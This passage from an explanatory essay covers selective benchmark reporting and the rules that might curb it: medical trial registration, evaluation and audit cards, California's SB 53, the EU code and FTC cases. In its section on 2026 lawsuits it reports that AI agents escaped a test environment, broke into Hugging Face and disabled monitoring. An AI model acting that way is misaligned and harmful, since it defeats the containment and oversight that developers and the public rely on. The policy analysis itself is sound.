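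A rule requiring developers to name the exact version they tested would be the easiest of these to follow. It would stop Larkspur from advertising the March checkpoint's score as Finch's, or at least make the substitution obvious. It would not prevent scores inflated by luck, because Larkspur could still release the best-scoring of 27 variants and name it precisely.

### Heart trials before and after registration

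Medicine has the most experience with advance registration. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Around 2000, investigators began to register such trials on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov, where they had to state their primary outcome, the main measure for judging the treatment.

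| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The fall in successes is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005). Most of the earlier papers also named a primary outcome, but readers could not tell whether the investigators had picked it after seeing the results.

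The best evidence that selection played a part comes from the later trials' other measurements. Twelve of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to present that measure as the main one, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, almost the same share as before 2000. Even a drug with no effect has about a 40% chance of showing a benefit on at least one of 20 independent measures at the usual threshold for significance.

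Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations:

- The later trials might have compared treatments with tougher alternatives. In fact, 64% of them used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones.
- Drug companies might have had less influence. But 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry money or donated medicine, which should have made positive results more likely.
- Investigators might have had fewer promising drugs to test. Kaplan and Irvin doubt this, because regulators had already approved all the treatments.
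- Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for any new treatment to show an extra benefit. They accept that this could explain part of the trend.
- The NHLBI had become more involved in designing and running trials, and may have preferred questions where the answer was truly uncertain.

No early trial was registered before publication and every later one was, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim. According to their table of start dates, 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, so many investigators probably registered their trials after starting them. Registration still committed them to an outcome before publication, but not always before the trial began.

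Success rates are also low among very large trials. Of the 120 covered in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. The normal rate for big trials may therefore lie between Kaplan and Irvin's figures of 57% and 8%. Registration probably did reduce reported successes, but we shouldn't expect an equally large drop in the share of benchmark wins in launch charts if AI developers adopt it.

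### Voluntary schemes for AI

No registry like ClinicalTrials.gov is in general use for AI. *Evaluation Cards*, which Reuel and colleagues put online in June 2026, comes closest to a public record of test results. The site combines information about the benchmark, the test run and the model. It flags a result if the settings needed to repeat it are missing, if only one party has reported it, or if two reports of it differ by more than 5%. Policymakers can read these warnings in plain language, and researchers can see which settings are missing.

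The design draws on 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who run tests or use the results. It covers 28 pieces of information about each benchmark, including its purpose and known limitations. The median benchmark had 10.7% of them. For agent tests, the plan and the limits on the agent were always missing.

The site gives no grades and cannot make anyone fill in a blank. More fundamentally, it is limited as a remedy for selection because it can flag missing settings only for published scores. If Larkspur published its ten wins with perfect documentation and withheld its ten losses, all ten cards would look excellent.

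Each card has a field for a link to an advance registration, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Some AI tests may still have been registered, since the field is new and the site collects most of its information automatically. Reuel and colleagues leave registration to separate systems and cite a protocol for it, PREP-Eval. No major developer appears to have registered the full list of benchmarks for a launch.

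STREAM covers chemical and biological tests, while *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that reports also say who did the testing, what access they had and who paid them. Staufer, Yang and colleagues scored 20 reports by developers and outside testers from 2023 to early 2025, giving each topic 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The overall average was 0.86. Scores were lowest for how the testers were chosen and paid, at 0.15, and for access and resources, at 0.35. The averages for four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so even one company did not follow a consistent standard.

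Developers can also fill in a template without reporting results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on the hosting site Hugging Face. Almost all had a model card, and 75.2% had something specific about safety. Often this was only a general disclaimer that the model might generate harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested it or what had gone wrong.

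### What the law requires

California has the most specific American law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main provisions, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, require a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Whenever the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments made under that framework, their results and the role outsiders played. A system card can serve as this report.

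The developer writes its own framework, including how it decides when a modified model needs a new report. Larkspur could define "substantially modified" to exclude a stronger setting that uses many parallel attempts.

SB 53 also bars developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models. A set of figures that are all true could still count as misleading. But the ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators added that exception while the bill was under discussion. They also took assessments of models in internal use out of the public reports and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is a small sum for a company launching a leading model. Only the state's attorney general can sue for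 the penalty, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign it. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act generally presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies that sign this chapter promise to elicit each model's abilities well enough to avoid underestimating them, which addresses the main weakness of dangerous-capability tests. They also promise to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's systemic risks, normally before release, though the public may see only a summary.

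US rules on deceptive advertising apply to every kind of claim, including coding scores. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose text, and alleged that the underlying model was built to work only on academic writing. Workado had to stop making such claims without reliable evidence, but paid no fine.

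The Workado case resembles one in which a company obtains a score under favourable conditions and advertises it for ordinary use. It was easier to prove than a selective launch chart would be, because the FTC had an outside result that contradicted the advertisement. The table gives a rough reading of how the three sets of rules would treat true but selective results. No court seems to have decided any of these questions for an AI launch.

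| Rules | Coding chart that omits the losses | No bias result | Bad result on biological weapons left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | allowed | allowed | probably a breach, if the developer's framework required the test |
| EU code of practice | allowed | probably allowed | probably a breach, if also left out of the report to the AI Office |
| US deceptive-advertising rules | possibly a breach | a breach only if other claims implied a good result | possibly a breach, if the company called the model safe |

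A coding chart would be most at risk under the advertising rules if the company used it to support a broad claim, such as calling its model the best at coding based on ten selected wins. Publishing the ten scores alone would be less risky. The company could respond that its technical report included the other results, as Google's did for Gemini Ultra, or that nobody takes a phrase like "world's smartest AI" literally.

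### Complaints and lawsuits in 2026

The complaints so far are about safety practices and safety claims, not benchmark charts. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company had not applied the safeguards its own framework required for such models (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Disputes like this one will continue because SB 53 holds companies to promises they write themselves. The Midas Project later made another complaint, about the missing risk tiers for GPT-6 Astra.

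Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. According to PPC Land, the state relies on its deceptive-practices law, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and contrasts OpenAI's public statements about safety with documented harms. In November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside human control (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

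California's case against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, comes closest to addressing selective reporting. It followed a July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how well it isolated and monitored its experiments. The title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules, but not SB 53.

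Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had disclosed only 27 publicly. These figures do not show which incidents OpenAI left out, and the Attorney General's Office may not know either, since it says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents. If the 27 were the most serious, OpenAI's selection made its record look worse than a random sample would have. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and that the lawsuit singled it out for a difficulty every major AI company has.

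Whatever the court decides, the investigation obtained the larger count, which no rerun could have revealed. The state had served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, and the count came from OpenAI's answers to investigators. A subpoena could obtain unpublished benchmark scores in the same way, though a state is unlikely to issue one over a coding chart.

California appears to have issued no fines under SB 53 as of early December 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) argues that the law can still be useful by generating evidence for later policy. The law relies on companies to assess their own models and gives public bodies some power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The paper also says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, or the state will mostly be checking whether a report exists.

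### Objections to compulsory tests and disclosure

When the list of tests is fixed, developers know exactly what to train for. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that even legitimate practice on a type of task can change scores a great deal. Fixed lists also become outdated. If a law passed in 2025 had required developers to report SWE-bench Verified, they would have had to keep reporting it after OpenAI found, a year later, that the test was both faulty and contaminated.

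A random draw would help with the first problem. Suppose a regulator keeps a pool of 100 benchmarks and draws 20 of them after Larkspur has finished training Finch. If Larkspur had trained towards 20 favourites, the draw would include only about four of them. Training towards all 100 would cost more and would be closer to making a better model. The regulator would need to replace old tests regularly, and running 20 agent benchmarks might be too expensive for a small developer.

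Companies may also object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to reveal what data they train on. The company called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The objection is weaker for test scores than for a harness that took months to develop, because developers voluntarily publish good scores, and a bad score reveals no more about how they built the model than a good one does. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and dangerous details if they describe what they removed, explain why as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

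The most serious objection is that a duty to publish results may discourage companies from testing. The economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analysed this problem in 1985. Suppose a model is equally likely to score 40, 60 or 80 on a bias test. Without any rule, sceptical readers assume that a company reporting no score is hiding a 40, so the company does better to run the test and publish the score. If the law makes companies publish every result they have, a missing score shows that the company never ran the test, and readers reasonably assume an average score of 60. Running the test would also give 60 on average, so the company skips it, which saves money and avoids the risk of a 40.

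A disclosure rule would remove less pressure to test than this argument suggests, because readers are less suspicious of missing results than it assumes. The more immediate risk is that a company's published findings can be used against it in court. California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at a rival company might conclude that it is safer not to test. A rule can avoid this by requiring companies to run tests as well as publish the results. SB 53 does this only in part, because it requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks but lets them choose the tests.
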